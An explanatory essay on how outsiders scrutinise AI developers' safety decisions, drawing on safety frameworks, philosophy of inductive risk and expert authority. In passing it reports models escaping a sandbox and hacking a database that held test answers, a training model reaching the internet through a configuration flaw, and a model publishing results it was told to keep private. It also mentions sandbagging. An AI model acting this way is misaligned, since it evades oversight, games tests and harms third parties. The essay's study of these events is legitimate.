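# Lay and public scrutiny of technical AI safety decisions

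## What is a technical AI safety decision, and who contests it from outside?

Technical AI safety decisions are judgements about how dangerous an advanced AI model is, which protections it needs and when to release it. The companies that build these models make such decisions largely by themselves. The decisions depend on tests that few outsiders can run and data that even fewer have seen, though a mistake may hurt people who never used the model. Lay scrutiny is examination and criticism of these decisions by non-specialists, such as users, reporters, campaigners, legislators and judges.

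Outsiders have something to scrutinise mainly because developers began to publish rules for themselves, called safety frameworks, that set out which capabilities trigger which safeguards. The first appeared in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The frameworks differ a good deal. METR found conditions for halting a release in nine of the twelve, and conditions for halting development in eight. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is convenient to follow step by step because it names the people who take each decision.

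### From the first test to release

Suppose a company that has copied OpenAI's rules is training a model called Heron. Before anyone tests Heron, someone has to choose what to test for. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical work, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. An ability must meet five criteria to join that list. There must be a plausible path from the ability to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must be able to measure the ability. The harm must reach that severity, must not have been possible with older tools, and must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

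So if Heron turns out to be extraordinarily good at persuading voters, none of these tests will detect it. OpenAI's earlier framework did cover persuasion, but in April 2025 the company removed it, saying it did not fit the criteria, and left the problem to its usage rules and misuse investigations. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported the change in Fortune a day after the date on the new version. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, found the company's argument unconvincing. Other companies with comparable expertise also drew the line differently. METR lists harmful manipulation among the dangers that Google DeepMind's framework covers, and persuasion among those that NVIDIA's covers.

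The next step is to run evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. Every model that the framework covers goes through automated evaluations, and OpenAI sets the pass marks in advance. Slower studies, such as laboratory experiments or attacks by hired specialists, can follow. The testers try to draw out as much as a determined attacker could, so they use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses and give it the best available tools.

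Suppose Heron solves 70% of a set of hacking tasks, and the pass mark was 75%. Heron may still be unsafe. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound, since better tools may get more out of the same model next month. Heron may also have underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. The company's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of its own leaders, reads the results and can conclude that Heron is over the line, under it, or in need of further testing. OpenAI says this conclusion reflects "holistic judgment" as well as scores.

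The line is a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires further safeguards or a halt. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. A model reaches High when it significantly widens existing routes to severe harm, for instance by automating whole cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical when it opens an unprecedented route to severe harm. Real threshold decisions have been about as uncertain as Heron's. In the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated a coding model as High in cybersecurity, admitting that it had no definitive evidence the model had reached that threshold but could not rule it out. *Path to Astra* records that later in 2026 OpenAI first judged that another model, Astra, might reach Critical, then gathered more evidence and concluded that it did.

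A company's own rules may not fully cover a finding of that kind. OpenAI's 2025 framework specified no safeguards for Critical models and only required the company to halt further development until it had specified some. In August 2026 OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework and had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

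If the panel rates Heron High, the company must decide which safeguards are enough. OpenAI distinguishes between misuse by a malicious user and misalignment, in which the model itself acts against what its developer or user intends. Staff write a report that lists, for each way harm could occur, a safeguard, the evidence that it works, and an estimate of the remaining risk. For malicious users, the evidence might be how often hired attackers succeed, or how quickly engineers fix a newly found way around the model's refusals. For misalignment, it might be whether monitors catch an agent deliberately built to misbehave.

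OpenAI's standard for leftover risk is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" it, with no number attached. Zach Stein-Perlman, an outside critic, argued in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards don't specify the level of assurance. OpenAI may also relax its protections if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, provided that OpenAI announces the change, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the competitor.

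The company may want to use Heron internally long before selling it, which is a separate decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, engineers confine the model to a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Once staff start working with the model, safety depends more on alignment tests and close monitoring.

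An incident in July 2026 showed why this stage matters. During a hacking test, two OpenAI models without their usual guardrails, one of them unreleased, escaped their sandbox and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and had the answers to the test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared this to a new aeroplane falling on bystanders during a test flight, in Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. In a second incident, on September 20, a model in training exploited a configuration flaw to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's account.

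Then somebody must decide whether to release Heron. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the decision, which includes accepting any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without them, since under the framework the group cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership and can demand reports and review decisions, which the board may reverse. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI announced that the committee would become an independent oversight body. Transformer reported that in July 2026 OpenAI pulled back an unreleased model that had, among other things, ignored an instruction to keep its test results private and posted them on a public website.

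The last decision is what to disclose. Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a report on its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results in each tracked category and its reasons for releasing the model, but reserves the right to redact or summarise this information to protect safety or intellectual property. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has also required large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

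### Who the outsiders are

Users know how a released model behaves in their own work, often in situations that no tester imagined. They can complain, publicise a failure or stop using the model. They have no experience of a model that the company uses only internally, so they could not know about the July incidents until somebody disclosed them.

Journalists can compare versions of a document, find people willing to talk, and tell a large readership about changes that were easy to miss. Watchdogs are independent groups that do similar work more slowly, checking a developer's conduct against its promises and the law. Independent researchers can test released models and judge whether a company's evaluation supports its conclusion, though usually without access to the unreleased model or the full results.

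Former staff know how a company makes decisions, including what a framework leaves out. Their knowledge starts to go out of date when they leave, and confidentiality may limit what they can say.

Legislators and courts have powers that the others lack. A legislature can turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty, and a court can order a company to produce documents or change its practices. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he alleges a public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, and that he counts the attack as one of 80 known incidents. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from those he objects to, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered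 Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI says he has singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

Bonta's case shows that being a layperson is a matter of degree and depends on the subject. He says that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive, a claim lawyers are trained to argue. He also says that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested dangerous models in an exploitable environment (L.A. Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Establishing that requires knowing how engineers build sandboxes and what OpenAI's staff had already seen these models do. A lawyer depends on experts for this as much as any newspaper reader does, though a lawyer can cross-examine them.

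Technical staff can also be laypeople. The engineer who wrote Heron's hacking test is a layperson on growing pathogens, and OpenAI notes that the outside specialists it consults on such subjects "may not necessarily be AI experts". The same engineer may know no more about the company's legal commitments. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to serve as its framework under California law. The Preparedness Framework stayed in force alongside it and includes practices that go beyond legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). Which document contains a promise is a question for a lawyer, and the answer may determine whether breaking that promise also breaks the law.

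### Contestation, participation and audit

Outsiders can have a say in technical AI safety decisions through participation or contestation. Participation happens through a process that the decision-maker or a public body has set up. For example, Anthropic recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its model Claude, and Meta has piloted citizens' assemblies. Contestation is a challenge from outside, on a question that the challenger picks.

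Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that companies have put too much weight on participation. The company chooses who takes part, and may leave out people nobody realized were affected. It also sets the agenda, and studies of practice suggest that it mostly asks for quick reactions to narrow questions rather than for help in deciding what the problem is. It then judges which recommendations are feasible. In the Heron case, a panel might discuss at length how politely the model should refuse a request and never hear that persuasion had dropped off the list of tests, whereas a reporter or rival researcher could raise that omission uninvited.

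Professional auditors are specialists who work by agreement with the company they assess. In November 2026 OpenAI signed such agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. Their embedded staff may see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, as each study requires. They can find things that no outsider could, but OpenAI agreed to the terms of their access and can decline to renew them. Within days, thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that the arrangement fell short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. thezvi could make this argument without any such access, by comparing the pledge with the terms.

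### What contestation requires

Cohen and Suzor name three conditions that outsiders need for their challenges to have any force. They draw the conditions from democratic theory and illustrate them with examples from corporate and public life, but they have not tested them and call for experiments. They concede that not every decision should be open to the same public, or to the same degree.

The first condition is the ability to organise. Critics who act together can pool money and technical knowledge, whereas most official channels, such as the button for reporting a harmful answer, handle one person's complaint at a time. An organisation can also keep pressing a point after a single critic has moved on. After leaving OpenAI, for example, Adler co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit that develops standards for controlling AI.

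Separation of powers, the second condition, means that several bodies inside and around a company can check one another. Cohen and Suzor cite OpenAI's crisis of late 2023 as a warning. The company's nonprofit board removed Altman without giving clear and specific reasons. Investors and staff pressed for his return, he came back, and most of the board resigned. The board formally had the final say, and Cohen and Suzor think this was part of the problem, because a body that can simply dismiss another has little formal incentive to explain itself. They prefer many partly independent checks, run by people management cannot easily dismiss. By that standard, the Safety Advisory Group is a weak check, because its members owe their seats to the executive they advise. Cohen and Suzor acknowledge that stronger checks slow decisions down.

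The third is information that does not come from the company alone. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, whose terms thezvi quotes, gives some idea of how independent such information can be. Six of Apollo's people will spend four months inside the company and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential material, but may not ask them to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. They may publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally attests to it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

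## How much of a safety decision is technical, and who should settle the rest?

The panel reviewing Heron can measure how often the model breaks into a practice network. To decide whether that is too often, its members must also judge how bad a real break-in would be and what people would lose if the company held the model back. Machine learning specialists have no particular training in weighing the two.

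Many scientists would like to keep that weighing out of their work. Hoyningen-Huene (2023), in *Objectivity, value-free science, and inductive risk*, explains that the ideal of value-free science allows moral and political values to guide the choice of topic but not the assessment of evidence. For example, a company may choose to test for biological weapons because it fears them.

### The argument from inductive risk

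Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that even a perfect scientist could not live up to this ideal. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses, but evidence never makes them certain. Heather Douglas (2009), in *Science Wars and Policy Wars*, points out that this is true even in sciences with a superb record of prediction. So the scientist has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be, which is an ethical judgement.

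Rudner argued that an inspector checking that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient ought to demand far more evidence than one checking a batch of belt buckles for defects, even if both use the same statistics. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

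The philosopher Carl Hempel later gave the name "inductive risk" to the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. He stressed that values add nothing to the evidence. For example, a manager's strong wish for Heron to be safe is not evidence that it is. Values only affect how much evidence is enough.

*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) extended the argument to earlier choices made in the laboratory. Any test can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. With a given test, a scientist can make one of these errors rarer only by making the other more common. Reducing both takes a better test, such as one with more animals. So a toxicologist who sets the level of statistical significance is also deciding, knowingly or not, whether to err towards banning a harmless chemical or approving a harmful one.

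Her cases come from research on dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Over more than a decade, three groups examined the same slides of rat liver and reported different results, because they used different standards for what counted as a cancerous lesion. A strict standard misses some real cancers and makes dioxin look safer than it is, while a loose one counts some harmless lesions as cancers and makes dioxin look more dangerous than it is.

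The people grading Heron's hacking test could easily end up in the same position. Suppose that in a few runs Heron found the weakness in the network but needed a hint to exploit it. Heron scores 70% if the graders count those runs as failures, and 76% if they count them as successes, which puts it over the 75% mark. Either choice could be made honestly, and the company's leaders may only see the final percentage.

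### A release decision in numbers

A simple rule is to hold Heron back when p × H exceeds B, where p is the probability that releasing it leads to serious harm, H is how bad that harm would be, and B is the benefit of release, in the same units as H. The rule assumes that the benefit arrives whether or not the harm does, and that holding the model back is worth zero.

Two members of the panel agree on every measurement, and both put the probability of harm, p, at 1% and the benefit of release, B, at 1. They disagree about how bad the harm would be, H. One sets H at 50, which makes the expected harm 0.5, less than the benefit, so she votes to release. Her colleague sets H at 200, gets an expected harm of 2, and votes to hold.

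More testing would settle the disagreement only if it moved p a long way. Someone who sets H at 50 will vote to release whenever p is below 2%, while someone who sets it at 200 will do so only when p is below 0.5%. If new tests put p at 0.3%, both will vote to release, and at 3% both will vote to hold. Between 0.5% and 2%, the outcome depends on whose H the company uses.

The two should also ask for different amounts of evidence, as Rudner would expect. Suppose that Heron can do harm only if a certain safeguard fails, and that testers can run independent trials of that safeguard. About 150 trials without a failure would give them 95% confidence that it fails less than 2% of the time, but they would need about 600 for the same confidence that it fails less than 0.5% of the time. The 95% level is itself a choice, and Rudner quoted a statistics textbook as saying there was "nothing sacred" about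 the usual levels.

Estimating H is partly technical. Specialists can estimate how many hospitals a cyberattack would disrupt, and for how long, but they have no special knowledge of how many cancelled operations are as bad as one death, or how to compare harm to strangers with benefits to customers. Companies have a particular problem because they may not bear most of the harm. If the company that makes Heron would suffer only a tenth of the damage, then counting only its own losses, it would put H at 20 rather than 200 and release the model without hesitation. Someone who gets no benefit from Heron, and who could lose a good deal if it escapes, would do the sum very differently.

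### Jeffrey's reply: report the probability and stop there

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, drew the opposite lesson from Rudner's argument. He thought that if accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgement, scientists should stop accepting hypotheses. They should say how probable a hypothesis is and let other people use that probability to decide what to do.

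Jeffrey imagined a batch of polio vaccine that has passed a test on a sample. A physician wants to give the vaccine to children, and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The same probability that the batch is free of live virus might be high enough for the monkeys and too low for the children. A scientist who only declares the batch safe or unsafe will serve one of them badly. Always using the stricter standard doesn't solve this, since the vet would throw away vaccine that was safe enough for monkeys. If the scientist reports the probability, the physician and the vet can each decide whether to use the batch.

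This picture is attractive for AI because the same finding about Heron bears on whether staff may use it, whether vetted security firms may have it, and whether any paying customer may. The panel could report that p is 1%, and someone with more right to do so could supply H and B.

Jeffrey admitted that his view had serious difficulties. It needs a theory of how evidence fixes a probability, and he doubted that anyone had a satisfactory one. It also looks nothing like ordinary science, in which textbooks state laws without attaching odds to them. Rudner had already argued that reporting a probability of 1% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 1%. Jeffrey replied that scientists had no business accepting that hypothesis either, though he counted the objection among the weightiest against him. The philosopher Isaac Levi defended value-free science differently, by distinguishing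 deciding what to believe from deciding what to do and arguing that only the latter required ethical values. Some philosophers still hold that nobody has refuted either defense.

Douglas's answer to Jeffrey is more practical. Before a probability reaches the person who has to act on it, scientists have chosen a method, sorted the doubtful data and picked an interpretation. Each choice carried its own risk of error, and the decision-maker can't correct for choices that nobody mentioned. She adds that people treat what scientists affirm as authoritative, so scientists share responsibility when a foreseeable mistake does damage. In *The Use of Science in Policy-Making*, also about dioxin, she concludes that regulators cannot claim that assessing a risk is free of values, even if a separate office decides what to do.

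For AI, I think Douglas is right about what a number can hide, and Jeffrey is right that a number would still help. Whether a scientist "accepts" a hypothesis matters less outside philosophy. OpenAI treated GPT‑5.3‑Codex as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, and it published the verdict without a probability. The verdict reflects a judgement that missing a dangerous model would be worse than restricting a harmless one. That judgement may well be sensible, but an outsider who wants to apply a different H has no probability to multiply it by. A rough probability and a note on how the graders treated doubtful runs would let the outsider at least attempt the calculation.

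### Questions that testing cannot answer

Sometimes nobody can give a believable estimate of p. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, used "trans-science" for questions that people can ask of science but that science cannot answer. One was whether a very small dose of radiation raises the mutation rate by half a per cent. Weinberg reported that a direct experiment, at the usual 95% confidence, would take about eight billion mice. Another was the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident, which engineers could measure directly only by running about a thousand reactors for ten thousand years.

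The release rule leads to the same conclusion when H is large. If H is a million and B is still 1, the panel should release Heron only if p is below one in a million. To show that, testers would need about three million trials without a failure, and the trials would have to resemble what real attackers will do next year. Some probabilities in a safety decision are much easier to get. A company can measure how often a filter misses a harmful request, for example, but it has no comparable way to measure the chance that a new model will one day escape its operators' control.

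Weinberg thought scientists had a duty to say where science ends and trans-science begins, and he saw a proper place for public debate beyond that line. Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz went further in *Science for the Post-Normal Age* (1993), which sorts problems by how uncertain the facts are and how much is at stake. When both are low, applied science is enough. When they are moderate, people rely on the judgement of a professional, such as a surgeon. When either is very high, Funtowicz and Ravetz call the situation post-normal, and they want an "extended peer community" to help check the quality of the evidence. This community would include people the decision affects, and it could draw on local knowledge and investigative journalism as well as published research.

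Their description fits a decision to release a model with unprecedented hacking ability well, but not a decision to fix a bug in the model's billing page. But uncertainty by itself gives outsiders no knowledge that experts lack. If no engineer can estimate the chance of losing control of Heron, a newspaper columnist can't either. The columnist can reasonably dispute how the company should behave while the chance is unknown.

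### What the frameworks leave undefined

A company could make that dispute easier by publishing its risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it is willing to accept. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, looked for one in the frameworks of the twelve companies that METR also covered. The researchers, then at SaferAI, scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern the whole process. One researcher first scored the governance criteria and another scored the rest, then two more reviewed all 780 scores.

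Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. On defining a risk tolerance, Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%.

None of the twelve states its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of casualties, while xAI's threshold for certain kinds of misuse is more than a hundred deaths or over a billion dollars in damage. Both give some idea of the severity, H, but neither gives the probability, p, that it would accept. The two documents use these figures for different purposes, but the figures are strikingly far apart, and it is hard to think of an experiment that would show which is correct.

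Stelling and colleagues also found that almost no company describes seeking outside guidance on how much risk to accept. Google DeepMind scored 10% on this criterion, for mentioning research and information shared in industry forums. No framework sets a numerical standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get round a model's refusals.

Several companies tie the acceptable risk to what their competitors do. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, unlike version 2.0, allows the company to justify a release partly on the grounds that it adds little risk beyond that from competitors' models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a careful company whose rivals continue regardless. This concern is fair, but tying acceptable risk to competitors also means that the least careful company can loosen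 the standard for everyone, even without new measurements of risk.

The low totals need careful interpretation. Stelling and colleagues describe their criteria as aspirational, and a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would still score only 54%. They scored published promises, so a company with good safety practices but a thin document would score badly. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Some of the documents are also out of date. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced the version they had scored.

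A developer can set a limit on the risk it will tolerate before anyone knows how to measure that risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did so in 1986, when it set a safety goal that a reactor should add no more than a tenth of one per cent to a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death. Engineers have argued ever since about whether particular reactors meet such goals, but they have a stated number to argue about.

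### What companies mean by "safety"

If companies say little in their frameworks about how much harm is acceptable, they may explain it elsewhere. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, examined 75 public documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched each company's website for words such as "harm", "trust" and "accountability" and collected the top 25 results per company, finishing by July 2025. They then coded the texts by hand for how the wording assigns authority and blame.

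These documents mostly describe safety as a continuing process in which a company anticipates risks, tests the model, releases it gradually, watches what happens and improves it. OpenAI writes that it can learn only so much in a laboratory, which is true, and Weinberg would have agreed. But this approach also makes it hard to say what counts as a failure, because a company can describe almost any accident as the kind of lesson it expected to learn from gradual release.

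De and colleagues found that the companies spread responsibility over themselves, governments, researchers and users, and leave it unclear who would answer for a particular harm. The companies invite collaboration but keep the power to set priorities. Anthropic asks for regulation as "surgical" as possible. Google says that self-regulation, or regulation shared with government, works best for the vast majority of problems. But in the same document, Google makes an exception for uses of AI that could transform society, saying that "to delegate such decisions to companies would be undemocratic".

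De and colleagues started from a broad definition of safety that covers inclusion and accountability, so it isn't surprising that they found the companies' definition inadequate. They acknowledge that their method is interpretive and that public documents may not reflect internal practice. Even so, the definition of safety determines which harms people count when they estimate H. If a company uses "safe" to mean only that a model won't cause a catastrophe, it can truthfully call a model safe even if that model misleads large numbers of voters.

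### Do experts judge risk better than the public?

So someone has to choose H, and at present the developer usually does. In *Citizen Participation and Environmental Risk* (1990), Daniel Fiorino, then at the US Environmental Protection Agency, distinguished three arguments for giving the public a say in such choices. The substantive argument is that lay people judge as soundly as experts, or notice things that experts miss. The normative argument is that people are entitled to influence decisions that affect them. The instrumental argument is that decisions work better, and meet less resistance, when the public has helped make them. It helps to keep these arguments separate because many people may misread a test result and still be entitled to a hearing.

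The journalist Walter Lippmann doubted the substantive argument. In *The Phantom Public* (1925), he described citizens as busy people who see public affairs from a distance and cannot master every question. He didn't want them to decide the merits, but he thought they could usefully judge whether the people in charge were following settled rules and were willing to submit to inquiry. A watchdog does something similar when it checks whether a developer has followed its own framework.

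Stephen Breyer, then a federal judge, thought that public alarm could do damage. In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), he described a waste site in New Hampshire that was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts of its soil on 70 days a year. A further clean-up costing $9.3 million would have raised this to 245 days, but no children were eating the soil because the site was a swamp. Breyer blamed a cycle in which public fears, reactions in Congress and regulators' uncertain methods made one another worse. He proposed that a small group of experienced civil servants, partly insulated from politics, set priorities across agencies.

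The legal scholar Cass Sunstein offers one explanation of such fears in *Probability Neglect* (2002). He argues that when an outcome is frightening enough, people stop paying attention to how likely it is. He cites an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee in which the typical student said they would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of an electric shock, and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. In terms of the release rule, the students nearly ignored p, and someone who has just read about an escaped model may do the same.

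In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reported surveys in which people ranked thirty activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters and a group of students both put nuclear power first, while experts put it twentieth. Lay people could give roughly sensible estimates of yearly deaths when asked. But their rankings also reflected whether a risk was new, uncontrollable, involuntary or potentially catastrophic, whereas the experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths.

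On Slovic's account, some of what looks like a public mistake about p is really a different view of H. Sunstein has replied that much of this difference is quick emotion, which people might not endorse on reflection. Both are probably right about some people. One way to tell which explanation fits someone is to give them the best available estimate of p. A person who stops objecting to Heron on learning that p is tiny was mistaken about p. But if they still object because the harm would be irreversible and would fall on people who never agreed to the risk, their objection is about values, and more data won't change it.

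John Dewey made a simpler case for listening to lay people in his reply to Lippmann, *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). He wrote that the person who wears a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. He also warned that experts who lose touch with everyone else become a class with interests of its own. The shoe comparison fits a chatbot that gives distressed users bad advice, because those users are likely to notice the problem before its engineers do. It fits an unreleased model less well, because the public hasn't used it yet.

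### Does knowing more give anyone the right to decide?

The philosopher Jason Brennan gives a reason to think it would matter morally if experts judged risks better on the whole. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), he imagines a jury that convicts someone after ignoring the evidence or without understanding it. The defendant has a complaint even if the trial followed every formal rule. Brennan generalises this into a competence principle, under which it is presumptively unjust to impose high-stakes decisions on people if the decision-makers are incompetent or act in bad faith.

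Brennan aimed this principle at voters, and it would count against letting a frightened public vote on whether to release Heron. But it helps developers less than it first appears to, because being good at testing models doesn't make someone good at deciding how much risk strangers should bear. A panel of excellent engineers may be competent to estimate p but unqualified to choose H. The principle also applies to careless decisions by able people, and outsiders can hardly rule out carelessness if the company won't publish its reasons. Brennan was writing about governments, which can force people to obey, and a company might say that it forces nobody. That is true of its customers, but not of a hospital that someone attacks with its model.

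The philosopher David Estlund denies that expertise confers any authority. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he calls the step from knowing better to being in charge the expert/boss fallacy, and replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know far better than a patient which operation would help, but still may not operate without the patient's consent.

He thinks democracy has authority partly because it tends to decide better than chance, in a way that all reasonable people could accept. Fairness alone isn't enough, since a coin toss is fair and nobody wants to settle Heron's release that way. His view leaves room for experts to advise and for institutions to restrain an ill-informed majority, but much less for a chief executive to accept a risk on everyone's behalf because the company employs the best testers.

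In *Republicanism* (1997), the political philosopher Philip Pettit offers the public a role that doesn't require it to make the decision. He holds that people are unfree when someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person is kind. His remedy for government is to let people contest its decisions. They need to know the reasons for a decision, and they need a way to object and a forum that will give the objection a proper hearing. He is concerned with private power too, since even a kind employer or husband can dominate people in this sense.

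For a developer, this would mean that critics could not veto Heron but could demand a response to the substance of their objections. Bystanders cannot protect themselves by switching to a competitor, so a company could not dismiss them by pointing to that option. A more serious difficulty is that a hearing after the fact does little for victims if the harm from a model is irreversible, whereas a person who successfully contests a tax bill can get the money back. The right to contest is therefore worth most before release, when outsiders know least.

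The instrumental argument is right that public involvement can make a decision easier to defend, and even a company with no interest in democracy may want it for that reason. But a company can also gain some acceptance from a consultation that changes nothing, and De and colleagues think that much of the industry's language of participation is symbolic in this way. Breyer believed that trust in an institution also depends on whether it does a difficult job well. On that view, a well-run consultation will not protect the reputation of a developer whose models keep escaping its control.

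### Aims for citizens, means for experts

In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), the philosopher of democracy Thomas Christiano argues that citizens should choose society's aims, including how to trade one against another, and that officials and experts should work out the means. This division seems to give each side the work it is good at. A legislature might decide, for example, that no AI release may carry more than a certain chance of an attack that kills a hundred people. A developer's engineers would then decide how to meet that limit, whether by filtering requests, monitoring accounts or selling only to vetted customers. Citizens would not need to understand the technical methods, but they would need some way of telling whether the engineers had met the limit.

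The usual objection is that aims and means cannot be cleanly separated. Monitoring every account may be very effective, but it takes away users' privacy. Selling only to vetted customers may shut out a small charity that needs help securing its network. People may also revise their aims when they learn what is possible. A voter who wanted no risk might reconsider on learning that this would mean no new models for ten years. And if Douglas is right, even the instructions for grading a hacking test can contain a value judgement.

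A few grading instructions deserve citizens' attention, though not necessarily a vote. To find them, the graders could score Heron's doubtful runs both strictly and generously and publish both results. If strict grading gave 60% and generous grading gave 66%, both would fall short of the 75% mark, and the choice between them could stay with the testers. If the results were 70% and 76%, the choice would decide whether the company treats Heron as dangerous. The testers would then have to explain what kind of mistake they were trying to avoid, and people who know nothing about hacking could reasonably tell them that they had picked the wrong one.

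## Can people without the expertise judge experts who disagree?

Someone who objects to how the testers graded Heron's doubtful runs still relies on the testers to say how many runs were doubtful. That works as long as specialists agree about the facts. Suppose instead that the company's head of testing says Heron's safeguards would stop almost any criminal from using it to break into a hospital's network, while an outside security researcher says an ordinary criminal could get past them in a weekend. A state legislator who can't test Heron herself has until Friday to decide whether to call a hearing.

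The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) called this the novice/2-expert problem in *Experts*. A specialist can judge a rival partly by comparing the rival's opinions with their own, but a novice either has no opinion on the subject or doesn't trust it enough to use it to choose between experts. Goldman thought novices often have more to go on than the philosopher John Hardwig had suggested when he called a layperson's reliance on experts blind. A juror who didn't see a crime can still find out whether a witness was there and how good the witness's eyesight is. Goldman listed five sources of comparable evidence about experts: the arguments they exchange, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their competence (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

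### Arguments the listener can't check

Experts say much that a novice cannot verify. If the researcher says that Heron's filter misses harmful requests when a user splits them across several accounts, the legislator may fully understand the claim and still not know whether it is true.

Goldman thinks a layperson can learn something from how each side in a dispute responds to the other. If a researcher answers every point a company makes, and the company never answers the researcher's points, the researcher probably knows the subject better. This is weak evidence, and Goldman warns against mistaking quick, smooth replies for it, since a well-coached witness can give them without knowing much.

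In disputes about AI, one side may also decline to answer for reasons other than ignorance. The head of testing may have a good answer but withhold it because it would teach criminals how to beat the filter. The researcher may sound more forthcoming only because they aren't bound by confidentiality. The legislator can ask the company to answer privately to a specialist she trusts. If the company refuses that too, secrecy is a much less convincing excuse.

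### Why a head count is weak evidence

She might then look for other experts and find an open letter in which a hundred of them call Heron dangerous. How much weight she should give the letter depends on how the signatories came to agree.

Suppose that 100 of 200 models are dangerous, and that an expert flags 80 of the dangerous ones and 20 of the harmless ones. She is four times as likely to flag a dangerous model as a harmless one, so her flag has a likelihood ratio of 4. Before she examines a model, the chance that it is dangerous is 50%. If she flags it, the chance rises to 80%, because 80 of the 100 models she flags are dangerous.

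The first expert flagged 100 models, of which 80 are dangerous and 20 are harmless. A second expert is equally accurate, but runs his own tests and makes his own mistakes. He also flags 64 of the 80 dangerous models and 4 of the 20 harmless ones. Since 64 of the 68 models they both flag are dangerous, confidence that such a model is dangerous rises from 80% to 94%. If he copies her instead, he flags the same 100 models, and confidence stays at 80%, even if 98 more experts copy her too.

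Goldman proved the general point with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Let H be the hypothesis that the model is dangerous, X the first expert and Y the second. Once X has endorsed H, Y's agreement multiplies the odds on H by

P(Y endorses H | X endorses H, and H is true) ÷ P(Y endorses H | X endorses H, and H is false).

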